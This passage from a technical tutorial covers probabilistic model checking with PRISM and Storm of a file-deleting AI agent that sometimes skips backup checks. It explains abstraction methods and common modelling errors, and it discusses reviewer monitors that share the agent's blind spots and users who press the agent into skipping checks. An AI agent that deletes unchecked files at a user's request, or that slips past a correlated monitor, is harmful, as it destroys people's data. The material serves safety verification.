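The agent that grows careless has a skip rate of 0.05 in one mode and 0.30 in the other, so no exact method can merge the two modes. The modeller can still merge them by using ranges of probabilities. For each transition, Schmidt and colleagues take the range from the lowest to the highest total probability among the merged states. "Working" has the same probabilities in both modes, so these stay fixed, while "deleting" now leads to harm with a probability between 0.05 and 0.30. The resulting interval model has four states and gives a probability of harm between 1.23% and 6.98%, a range that contains the true value of 2.33%.

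Whether this range is good enough depends on the specification. It proves that the agent meets a limit of 7% and violates a limit of 1%. It doesn't show whether the agent meets a limit of 2%, so the modeller has to keep the modes separate to check that limit.

A simpler option is to average the merged states, which gives a skip rate of 0.175 and a probability of harm of 4.19%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that an averaged model can give too high or too low a value, whereas the interval model always contains the true one. The careless agent shows one direction of the error, and an agent with the opposite habit shows the other. Suppose it skips 30% of checks until its first checked deletion and 5% afterwards:

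| Agent | True risk | Averaged model | Interval model |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful at first, then careless | 2.33% | 4.19% | 1.23% to 6.98% |
| careless at first, then careful | 6.17% | 4.19% | 1.23% to 6.98% |

With a limit of 5%, the averaged model would pass the second agent, even though that agent violates the limit. An average with the right weights would give the correct risk, as the pooled skip rate of 9.5% did for the first agent. But the weights depend on how often the agent is in each mode, which has to be measured from a log or computed by solving the detailed model.

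Another approach merges states that are nearly alike and limits the resulting error. If two states' total probabilities of moving into each block differ by at most ε, then the probabilities of what happens over the next *k* steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018, *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)*). For ε = 0.001, this limit is 1.2 percentage points after 12 steps and 9.5 after 100. For the two skip rates, ε is 0.25, and the limit is 94 points after ten steps.

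The standard version of this method uses the probabilities of one merged state for the whole block. Zacchia Lun and colleagues instead derive a "virtual" state from all the merged states, which makes the one-step error smaller or at worst equal. For the two skip rates, a virtual state with a rate of 0.175 would halve the error to 0.125. That rate equals the plain average, but the method also gives a limit on the error. The limit must hold for every specification and every sequence of steps, so it is too loose for runs of a dozen or more steps unless the merged states are almost identical.

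### Keeping the agent's choices apart from the merging

An interval model can give looser bounds than the merged states justify. Suppose the agent skips 5% of checks and has two modes. The slow mode has the usual rates, finishing with probability 0.08 and deleting with probability 0.02 per step. The fast mode doubles both rates, so the probability of harm is 1.23% in either mode. The interval model also allows the agent to finish at the slow rate and delete at the fast rate, which neither mode does. It therefore bounds the probability of harm between 0.62% and 2.44%, which again leaves the 2% limit undecided.

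A stochastic game, which is an MDP with two players, avoids these impossible mixtures. Whenever the system enters a merged state, the opponent picks which of the original states it is in, and then the scheduler makes the agent's choice there. The opponent must take all its probabilities from one mode, slow or fast. Since both modes carry the same risk, the lower and upper bounds are both 1.23%.

The game also separates open choices in the original model, such as which file the agent deletes, from those that arise only because the modeller merged states. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) warns that treating them as one kind gives very loose bounds. Suppose the careless agent can delete either project files, which matter, or scratch files, which don't. If one scheduler controls both the choice of file and the skip rate, the probability of harm lies between 0% and 6.98%. You can't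 tell from this range whether its width comes from the agent or from the merging.

*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011) solves four versions of the game, which differ only in what each player aims for. For the careless agent they give these bounds:

| Bound | Scheduler aims for | Opponent aims for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower bound on the maximum | harm | no harm | 1.23% |
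| upper bound on the maximum | harm | harm | 6.98% |
| lower bound on the minimum | no harm | no harm | 0% |
| upper bound on the minimum | no harm | harm | 0% |

The minimum is exactly 0%, since the agent can always pick scratch files. The maximum is at least 1.23%, so the agent violates a limit of 1%. The single range of 0% to 6.98% was not enough to show this. The true maximum is 2.33%.

Schmidt and colleagues compared averaging, intervals and games on standard benchmark models and found that games performed best overall. Games are more precise, but all three kinds of model have the same number of merged states and take similar effort to solve.

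### Splitting the merged states again

Storm starts with the coarse division of states that the specification suggests, builds the game and solves it. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits a block of merged states and repeats. Otherwise it returns the bounds. Storm builds the game directly from the PRISM or JANI text without listing the original states, so it can handle huge or even infinite models.

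The program also has to decide which block to split. *MeGARA* (2014), which applies games to models with continuous time, looks for merged states in which the lower and the upper bound rely on different choices. If the choices were the same everywhere, the two bounds would be equal. For the careless agent, this leads to two splits:

1. With both modes merged, the bounds are 1.23% and 6.98%. In "deleting", the lower bound relies on the careful mode and the upper bound on the careless one, so the program splits "deleting".
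2. The bounds stay the same, because the merged state "working" can now lead to either kind of deletion. The choices differ there, so the program splits "working".
3. The modes are now fully separate, and both bounds are 2.33%.

The first split does not narrow the bounds, so a program that stopped whenever this happened would stop too early.

Another way to choose which details to leave out is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a loop that TriCEGAR describes as planned but not yet built. When the coarse model violates the specification, the program looks for a counterexample, which is behavior that causes the violation, and tests whether the original model can behave the same way. If the original model cannot, the program splits the blocks that made the false violation possible.

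*Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026) notes that in model checking without probabilities, the reason for a violation is typically one path through the model. With probabilities, one path is rarely enough. Suppose the original file-deleting agent, whose risk is 1.23%, has to meet a limit of 1%. On the most likely path to harm, the agent starts work, decides to delete and skips the check. This path has a probability of only 0.1%. All other paths to harm are longer and less likely, and it takes at least 50 of them together to exceed 1%.

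Chadha and Viswanathan show that lists of paths, and several other proposed forms of counterexample, cannot explain every violation in an MDP. They instead use a small MDP that violates the specification on its own, with a record of which coarse-model state each of its states represents. For the 1% limit, the states "working", "deleting" and "harmed" are enough, with the loop at "working" and the return from "deleting" to "working". Every transition is necessary. For example, without the return, the probability of harm would be exactly 1%, which the limit allows.

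Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but finding a minimal one, from which nothing can be removed, takes polynomial time. A minimal counterexample may be larger than the smallest, but it serves the same purpose.

With a limit of 5%, the merged model of the careless agent can break the limit by skipping 30% of checks from the start. The original agent cannot do this, because it skips only 5% of checks before its first checked deletion. The program therefore separates the two modes and eventually finds that the agent meets the limit.

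### Splitting while building the model

Both loops solve a complete coarse model before each split. The algorithm in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) instead splits states while building the model. Each node has one concrete state and a description of all the states the node stands for. At first, the description covers every state. When the algorithm finds a command that only some of the described states can take, it narrows the description until all the states it covers can take the same commands. It then corrects the earlier nodes to match.

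Nothing in the folder model reads the step counter, so no description would mention it. The program would merge all the counter's values without being told that they are irrelevant. The probability it computes is exact.

Szekeres and colleagues tested the algorithm on 104 combinations of model and specification from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. One network protocol shrank from 4,632 to 1,559 states and another from 67,741 to 24,837, while some models did not shrink at all. However, the more complicated construction often added more time than the smaller model saved.

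They also combined it with a method that samples runs and stops once its upper and lower bounds are close enough. This leaves part of the model unbuilt and its descriptions coarse. In one case, the combination reduced the number of states further, from 1,888 to 239.

### Removing variables from the program text

People can also choose what to leave out. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) presents a tool that removes user-selected variables from a model's text. It first estimates which values each variable can have at each point of the program. It then replaces each step that reads a removed variable with one step for each possible value.

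The tool can make two versions of the reduced model. One allows everything the original can do and possibly more, so if it has no harmful runs, neither does the original. The other allows only what the original can certainly do, so if it has a harmful run, the original does too. If neither version settles the question, the user has removed too much detail. The tool never has to build the full model because it changes only the model's text.

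Jamroga and Kim tested it on a postal voting system with three candidates, and on a ring of AI agents that share what they have learned while an attacker impersonates one of them:

| Model | Full model | After removing variables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 voters | 5.1 million states | 42,100 states |
| 6 voters | out of memory | 290,000 states |
| 5 AI agents | 21 million states | 150,000 states |
| 6 AI agents | out of memory | 2.8 million states |

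The savings grow with the size of the system, and for the AI agents they rose from 77% with two agents to 99.29% with five. Both tests used yes-or-no questions without probabilities. *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to systems with clocks, also without probabilities.

In a probabilistic model, a scheduler could choose among the possible values of the removed variable, and the checker would return a range of probabilities. If the modeller removes the step counter from the folder model, the scheduler's choice doesn't affect the result, which stays exact. If the modeller removes `checked` from the file-deleting agent, the backup check becomes the scheduler's choice, and the range is again 0% to 20%.

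### Storing more states without removing any

Storing the states compactly can postpone the need to leave out details. A decision diagram does this with a graph that branches on one variable at a time and stores identical parts only once. In the folder model, 1,024 of the 59,049 combinations of file statuses contain no lost file. A list of them has 1,024 entries, but a diagram needs only ten branching nodes, one for each file. PRISM stores transition probabilities in a similar form, with numbers at the ends of the branches.

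These diagrams stay small only if the model is regular. *Reduction Methods on Probabilistic Control-flow Programs for Reliability Analysis* notes that checkers that list each state separately are faster on relatively small models, so a model already reduced to 198 states gains nothing from a diagram.

### Automatic refinement or the modeller's judgement

Researchers disagree about whether modellers or automatic methods should decide what to leave out. In *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Kim (2023) say that making a good abstraction is an art that depends on the modeller's knowledge of the domain. They argue that automatic refinement, which preserves the answer exactly, is hard to compute or shrinks the model too little, and often both. By contrast, Winkler and colleagues argue that changing models by hand is tedious and error-prone.

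The measurements give each side some support. Winkler and colleagues and Szekeres and colleagues mostly reported reductions by a factor of three to five, which fits the observation by Kim and colleagues that exact methods typically gain up to a factor of ten. Removing chosen variables shrank the five-voter and five-agent models by factors of about 120 and 140. But the program reduced the logic-gate model from 930 to 207 states even though its developers had already optimised it.

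Jamroga and Kim chose which variables the tool should remove, and every reduced model that fitted into memory gave a conclusive answer. Their tests therefore do not show how often an outsider would remove the wrong variable. Even sensible choices can reduce the model by different amounts. With six voters, removing the record of how each voter had voted left 2.3 million states, compared with 4.9 million after removing the record of how the ballot papers had been delivered.

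Schmidt and colleagues try to automate the choice of which details to leave out. Their program searches for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee a high or a low probability of a given event, then merges states to which the same sets apply. It finds, for example, that the passenger is irrelevant to the taxi's battery. This made many models smaller with hardly any loss in the quality of the best policy. However, the program has to solve the whole model before it can simplify it, and the search for the facts alone could take up to 12 hours. It is useful mainly because facts found on a small version of a model often apply to larger versions too.

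It is probably best for most modellers to choose which details to leave out themselves and have a tool compute the effect on the answer. With intervals, games or variable removal, a bad choice leads to a range that is too wide to use, but with an average or an unexamined deletion it can lead to a wrong verdict. Counting how many of the ten files are in each state, instead of tracking each file, reduces the folder model by a factor of nearly 900. That is far more than any automatic method here achieved without approximation, but the modeller has to know that the files are interchangeable.

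Checking a small version of the model with and without a detail can test whether that detail matters. With two files and a counter up to 20, the detailed folder model has 567 states and the reduced one has 18, so PRISM can check both within seconds. If the answers differ, a guard probably depends on the counter or the files are not interchangeable. If they agree, the reduced model may still give a different answer for ten files, for example because the agent starts deleting in bulk once a folder holds more than five.

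## Modelling mistakes that give a correct specification a false verdict

A model can keep every detail that matters and still give a false verdict because one of its lines is wrong. The examples here all check the file-deleting agent against the same correct specification, a probability of harm of at most 2%. They set `p_skip`, the probability that the agent skips a backup check, to 0.10 unless they name another rate. At 0.10 the risk is 2.44%, so a correct model rejects the agent, and a mistake that lowers the result can turn that into a false pass. At 0.05 the risk is 1.23%, so the agent already passes and the same kind of mistake would not change the verdict.

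### An unsafe action that cannot happen

A modeller who knows that nobody should delete a file without a backup might write the files module like this:

```
module files
  lost : bool init false;

  [delete] checked -> true;   // faulty: no command for !checked
endmodule
```

This line models a rule that the agent should follow as a constraint that the file system enforces. After a skipped check, the files module blocks the deletion, and the agent has no other command available. By default, PRISM adds a self-loop to the deadlocked state and prints a warning, so the run stays there forever and never reaches the loss. The probability of harm in the model is therefore 0, and the specification holds for every skip rate, even 100%.

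The warning is easy to overlook in a long log. PRISM's guide to running the tool explains that older versions stopped with an error instead, and that the switch `-nofixdl` restores this behaviour. The query `P=? [ F "deadlock" ]` gives the probability of harm that the mistake hides. Here it is 2.44%, because every run that should have ended in harm gets stuck instead.

If the real file system refuses unchecked deletions, its model still needs a separate command for them, `[delete] !checked -> true`, so that the agent can continue and every run can reach its end.

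A deadlock check misses a blocked action if the agent can do something else in the same state. With an extra command `[wait] s=2 -> true`, the agent waits forever instead of deleting, and PRISM reports no deadlock. The query `P=? [ F ended ]` still reveals the problem, because it returns 97.6% instead of the correct model's 100%. The average number of deletions before the run ends also becomes infinite, since PRISM assigns an infinite reward when some runs never end.

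Modules that only record events can block them too. PRISM's documentation recommends a small extra module for computing the probability that an action occurs. Its example has one command for the first occurrence and another that accepts all later ones. The second command looks superfluous, and a modeller might leave it out:

```
module observer
  seen : bool init false;
  [delete] !seen -> (seen'=true);   // faulty: blocks later deletions
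endmodule
```

The guard `!seen` allows only one deletion per run, so the probability of harm falls to 0.2 × 0.10, or exactly 2%, which the limit allows. Another 3.6% of runs get stuck at their second deletion. Replacing the guard with `true` repairs the module.

A misspelled action name has the opposite effect. If the files module has `[delet]` where the agent has `[delete]`, the modules no longer share an action, so each moves on its own. The command `[delet] !checked -> (lost'=true)` is enabled from the start because `checked` is initially false. Files then disappear while the agent is still reading or after it has finished, and PRISM returns a risk of 100% even for the agent whose true risk is 1.23%.

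### Overlapping guards in a Markov chain

A modeller who sees the deadlock warning may try to silence it with a command that always applies:

```
[delete] true     -> true;          // faulty: covers unchecked deletions too
[delete] !checked -> (lost'=true);
```

After a skipped check, the guards of both commands are true. PRISM chooses between such commands with equal probability in a Markov chain, so half of the unchecked deletions do no damage in the model. The result is 1.23%, and the agent passes.

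The equal split applies even when the file contains no probabilities. Egolf (2024), in *Probability queries for non-determistic transition systems*, asked on the PRISM forum what `P=?` would compute for such a model. Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that PRISM selects commands within a single module uniformly at random, and advised checking the model's behaviour in the simulator. A user who doesn't know this could mistake the output for a property of the system.

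A modeller can quickly test a Markov chain for unintended nondeterministic choices by changing `dtmc` to `mdp` in the first line and computing both `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?`. The two results agree if no guards overlap and the modules never compete. With the faulty lines, they are 0% and 2.44%.

### Labels and counters that never reach their value

A label can be empty, which means that no reachable state satisfies it:

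```
label "harm" = lost & s=2;   // faulty: never true
```

The `delete` action sets `lost` to true and `s` to 0 in the same step, but the modeller assumed that the loss happens while the agent is deleting, when `s` is 2. The probability of harm is therefore 0, and this time no deadlock reveals the mistake. The query `E [ F "harm" ]`, which checks whether any run can reach harm, returns false. The switch `-exportlabels` lists the states that satisfy each label, and none satisfy "harm". The list also shows when a label is too wide. For example, `label "harm" = !checked` holds in the start state, so the probability of harm is 100%.

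An empty harm label is correct if the environment rules the harm out, but it can also result from a modelling mistake. To tell the two cases apart, the modeller can remove the safeguard from the model and check that "harm" becomes reachable. If the label stays empty, the safeguard was not the reason for the zero probability of harm.

Counters cause a similar mistake. Imagine an agent that skips 5% of its checks during its first ten working steps and 30% afterwards. The modeller adds a counter `t` to the agent module:

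```
t : [0..10] init 0;                  // working steps so far
formula skip = t>10 ? 0.30 : 0.05;   // faulty: t never exceeds 10
```

Every update in the `step` command also contains `t'=min(t+1,10)`, which keeps the counter within its range. Because the counter stops at 10, the higher skip rate never applies, and the model gives a 1.23% probability of harm. The correct value is 3.70%, because 43% of runs get past the tenth step and face a 6.98% risk from there. A counter can stop at its upper limit if that value stands for "this many or more", but here the range has to extend to 11. Adding `label "late" = t>10` would have revealed the mistake, because no state would have satisfied it.

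Without the `min`, the counter would leave its range, and PRISM would report an error instead of building the model. Anuroop (2015) posted such an error message to the PRISM forum. It included a warning that updates may give out-of-range values and a suggestion to "strengthen the guard". Someone replied that the update itself was probably the mistake. Strengthening the guard of `step` here by adding `t<10` would stop the agent from taking an eleventh step, 43% of runs would end in a deadlock, and the probability of harm would fall to 0.70%.

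### One step, two units of time

Modules that synchronise take a step together, but nothing in PRISM guarantees that the step means the same thing in both. Suppose the agent's software stops every run after 60 seconds:

```
module timer
  sec : [0..60] init 0;            // seconds since the start
  [step] sec<60 -> (sec'=sec+1);   // faulty: a step takes 5 seconds
endmodule
```

The formula `ended` also has to include the case where time runs out. A step is one tool call in the agent module but one second in the timer. If a call takes five seconds, the real agent gets 12 working steps, not 60. Its risk is 1.57%, which meets the specification. The model gives 2.42%, so the check fails even though the time limit makes the system safe enough.

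Replacing the command with `[step] sec<=55 -> (sec'=sec+5)` corrects the units. If the length of a call varies, discrete steps represent time poorly, and PRISM offers two other kinds of model for this. In a continuous-time Markov chain, each event has a rate *r* and takes 1/*r* time units on average. A probabilistic timed automaton is an MDP with clocks. In an example from PRISM's older manual, a message can be sent only after one time unit and must be sent within two.

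### A user's request as a probability

In tests on a shared folder, users asked the agent to skip the backup check before one deletion in six, and the agent agreed to 30% of these requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 5%, which the modeller writes into the Markov chain:

```
const double p_skip = 0.05;   // faulty: depends on who is asking
```

PRISM returns 1.23%, and the specification holds. But a user who wants other people's files gone will ask every time. The request should be an open choice, and only the agent's answer to it a probability:

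```
[ask]     s=1 -> 0.7:(s'=2)&(checked'=true) + 0.3:(s'=2)&(checked'=false);
[not_ask] s=1 -> (s'=2)&(checked'=true);
```

With `mdp` in the first line, `Pmax` is 6.98%, so the specification fails. This is more informative than the 20% obtained by leaving the whole check open, because it still accounts for the agent refusing most requests. Accounting for those refusals is justified only if a user cannot ask again. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 83%, and the probability of harm would rise to 17.2%.

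The figure of 1.23% makes sense as an average. If one user in six always asks and the others never do, the average risk per run is 1.16%. An operator who promised at most 2% averaged over the users in the test has kept that promise, but one who promised it to each folder owner has not. The average also changes with the mix of users, and tests with employees or paid volunteers probably include few people who are trying to cause damage.

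### An agent and a reviewer with the same blind spots

A common safeguard is a second program that reviews what the agent does. Suppose the agent skips 10% of its checks, and a reviewer that should stop unchecked deletions fails in 10% of cases. The modeller lets both draw at random in the same step:

```
// in module reviewer
[check] true -> 0.10:(miss'=true) + 0.90:(miss'=false);   // faulty
```

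PRISM multiplies the probabilities of synchronised commands, so in the model the agent skips the check and the reviewer misses it in 1% of deletions. The probability of harm per run is then 0.25%, a tenth of the risk without a reviewer. Synchronising the commands introduced the assumption that the two errors are independent, without anyone deciding that they were.

If the agent and the reviewer run on the same language model, or have learned from similar text, the same cases may mislead both. At worst, the reviewer fails exactly when the agent does. Both errors then occur in 10% of deletions, and the probability of harm is 2.44%, the same as with no reviewer. In general, if two errors have probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability that both occur is at least max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and at most min(*a*, *b*).

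Partial overlap is more likely than either extreme. Suppose a fifth of deletions involve files with misleading names, and the agent and the reviewer each fail on half of these and on no others. Both still have an error rate of 10%, but they fail together in 5% of deletions, five times as often as the product suggests. To represent this, the modeller adds a variable `hard`, sets it when the agent decides to delete, and makes both error rates depend on it:

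```
formula p_skip = hard ? 0.5 : 0;
formula p_miss = hard ? 0.5 : 0;
```

The model now assumes that the two draws are independent only among files of the same kind, which is a much weaker assumption. The modeller can also measure the overlap by running the reviewer on the agent's own mistakes rather than a general test set. The agent meets the 2% limit as long as the reviewer misses no more than about 82% of the skipped checks. Multiplying the two error rates amounts to assuming that the reviewer misses 10% of them, so the verdict still holds when the errors overlap considerably. The same overlap would undermine a design that relies on the full tenfold reduction.

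*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that computes an upper limit on the probability of a policy violation without assuming independence. The monitor records how earlier tool calls have passed information from file to file and, before the agent makes each new call, calculates how likely that call is to leak something confidential.

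In their example, the file `a.txt` is confidential with probability 0.9 and `b.txt` with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on `a.txt`, which fails with probability 0.1. It then joins the result with `b.txt` and sends it to an outside company. If all three events are independent, the redacted part is still confidential with probability 0.09, and the risk of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%

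The risk is highest, at 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%, when the tool fails only on confidential material and never when `b.txt` is confidential. A monitor that blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more would allow the message under the first calculation and block it under the second. Running the redaction tool twice makes the difference larger. Assuming the runs are independent reduces the calculated failure probability from *p* to *p*², but a tool that misses a phone number once will probably miss it again, so the true probability stays near *p*.

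To find the worst case exactly, a program would have to search all joint distributions of the events, and the number of possible outcomes doubles with each event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events. Their result can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, and the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average on two sets of agent runs.

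The researchers tested the monitor on 197 recorded runs of shell commands and 377 runs of agents with tools, using randomly generated probabilities. They counted a violation when the worst-case risk was above a limit of 20%. Their monitor blocked all the violations, while a method that assumes independence blocked 60% in the first set and 88% in the second. The test therefore shows that the approximation is close to the exact worst case, but not how often the errors of real tools coincide.

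When two failures share a cause, assuming they are independent understates the risk if harm requires both, but overstates it if either one is enough. For example, if two files each have a 20% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 36% if they are independent, but only 20% if they are always both confidential or both harmless. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that all input files were positively correlated, about 39% of the calls blocked at the 20% limit by the method that assumes independence were acceptable. The share was about 2% for their own method, which can take known correlations into account.

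Without the independence assumption, the upper bound on the probability of failure can become useless in long runs. If each of 100 steps fails with probability 1%, the bound on the probability of at least one failure is 100%, compared with 63% for independent steps. The method also assumes that an attacker cannot influence the failure rates, so it does not cover a user who keeps asking. It assesses one run as it unfolds, while a model checker covers every run that the model allows. A PRISM model can avoid assuming independence by including a shared cause such as `hard`, or by making the reviewer's behaviour a nondeterministic choice.

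### An agent that has changed since the log

A line can be correct when the modeller writes it and false a month later:

```
const double p_skip = 0.05;   // 300 deletions, prompt version 3
```

If the operator installs a new language model or edits the prompt, the skip rate may rise to 10%, but PRISM will still return 1.23% because the file hasn't changed. The comment at least lets a reader notice that the agent now runs on prompt version 5.

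Adding the new runs to the old log does not immediately fix the problem. If half of the logged deletions come from each version, the pooled skip rate is 7.5% and the probability of harm is 1.84%. The model therefore satisfies the specification, although the agent in use violates it. The log has to be split by version, even though each part then gives only a wide range for the skip rate.

In ordinary use, the operator needs about 740 runs, which include about 180 deletions, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. By then about 18 runs will have ended in harm. The operator can instead run the same 180 deletions in a copy of the file system on the day of the change, without harming anyone.

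New tools can make a model's states out of date. Suppose the agent gets a tool `sync` that makes one folder identical to another and silently deletes whatever the other folder lacks. The rule that maps log entries to states counts only `delete` calls as deletions, so it classifies `sync` as ordinary work. Collecting more data won't reveal the lost files, because the rule will misclassify the new `sync` calls too. The rule should stop with an error for any tool name it doesn't cover, so that somebody has to decide which state the tool belongs to.

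### A validation routine

Seven checks, roughly in order of effort, catch the mistakes described here.

1. Check that every label is reachable. `prism agent.prism -exportlabels stdout` prints the states for each one. It helps to define labels for intermediate situations too, such as `s=2 & !checked`, and for every threshold that a guard or formula mentions.

2. Look for deadlocks with `-nofixdl`, which makes PRISM list them. The query `E [ F "deadlock" ]` also produces a path to one, which usually points to the missing command. If the model is too large to build, `-simpath 'deadlock,repeat=100'` searches random runs instead. That is less reliable, since 100 runs would miss the blocked deletion about 8% of the time. The switch `-exportbsccs` lists the groups of states that a run can never leave. For the file-deleting agent, these should be "finished" and "harmed" and nothing else.

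3. Read simulated runs by hand, next to logged ones. `-simpath 100 stdout` prints the action and all the variables at each step. A reader would see the timer at 12 seconds after 12 tool calls where the log shows a minute. Random runs rarely contain the interesting cases, however. Ten runs of the agent that skips 5% of its checks contain no unchecked deletion about 88% of the time. In the graphical simulator the modeller can choose each transition and steer the run into the rare branch.

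4. Solve small cases on paper. Extreme values are the easiest, and they need no data. With a skip rate of 1, the probability of harm must be 20%. The model with the blocked deletion gives 0%, and the one with overlapping guards gives 11.1%. With a finishing rate of 0, the agent works until it causes harm, so the answer must be 100%, but the faulty observer makes it 10%.

5. Run the model in a second tool through JANI. Momba can pass a JANI model to Storm or the Modest Toolset. A second tool catches numerical errors, which matter when the result is close to the limit. With the faulty observer the probability is exactly 2%, and a rounding error in either direction decides the verdict. Storm has a slower exact mode for such cases. A converted file contains the same modelling mistakes as the original, though, so both tools would return 0% for the blocked deletion. It is a stronger test if a second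 person writes the JANI model from a description of the system, without seeing the PRISM code.

6. Compare the model with runs that the modeller did not use to build it. Every logged run should be a possible path through the model, and a single unchecked deletion in the log refutes the model that blocks it. The frequencies should also match at points within a run, since agreement on the overall rate can hide missing memory. It is better to hold back the newest runs than a random sample, because a random sample contains the same mixture of agent versions as the rest.

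7. Vary each assumption and note where the verdict changes. For the agent with a skip rate of 5%, the limit breaks when the skip rate rises above 8.2%, the deletion rate above 3.3% or the finishing rate falls below 4.9%. Each can therefore be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 on its own. The modeller should also replace each probability that a person could influence with an open choice, and each pair of independent errors with a shared cause.

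The table shows the first check that would normally expose each mistake.

| Mistake | Faulty result | Correct result | Exposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked deletion blocked | 0% | 2.44% | labels |
| observer accepts one deletion | 2.00% | 2.44% | deadlocks |
| misspelled action | 100% | 1.23% | simulated runs |
| overlapping guards | 1.23% | 2.44% | simulated runs, if steered to a skipped check |
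| "harm" true in no state | 0% | 2.44% | labels |
| counter stops too early | 1.23% | 3.70% | labels, if one covers the threshold |
| seconds counted as tool calls | 2.42% | 1.57% | simulated runs |
| log mixes two versions | 1.84% | 2.44% | newest runs held back |
| request rate from tests | 1.23% | up to 6.98% | varied assumptions |
| reviewer assumed independent | 0.25% | up to 2.44% | varied assumptions |

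The first five checks concern the file, so the modeller should repeat them after every edit, which takes minutes for a model of this size. The last two depend on how the agent and its users behave, so a new language model, prompt or tool is a reason to repeat them even if the file hasn't changed.
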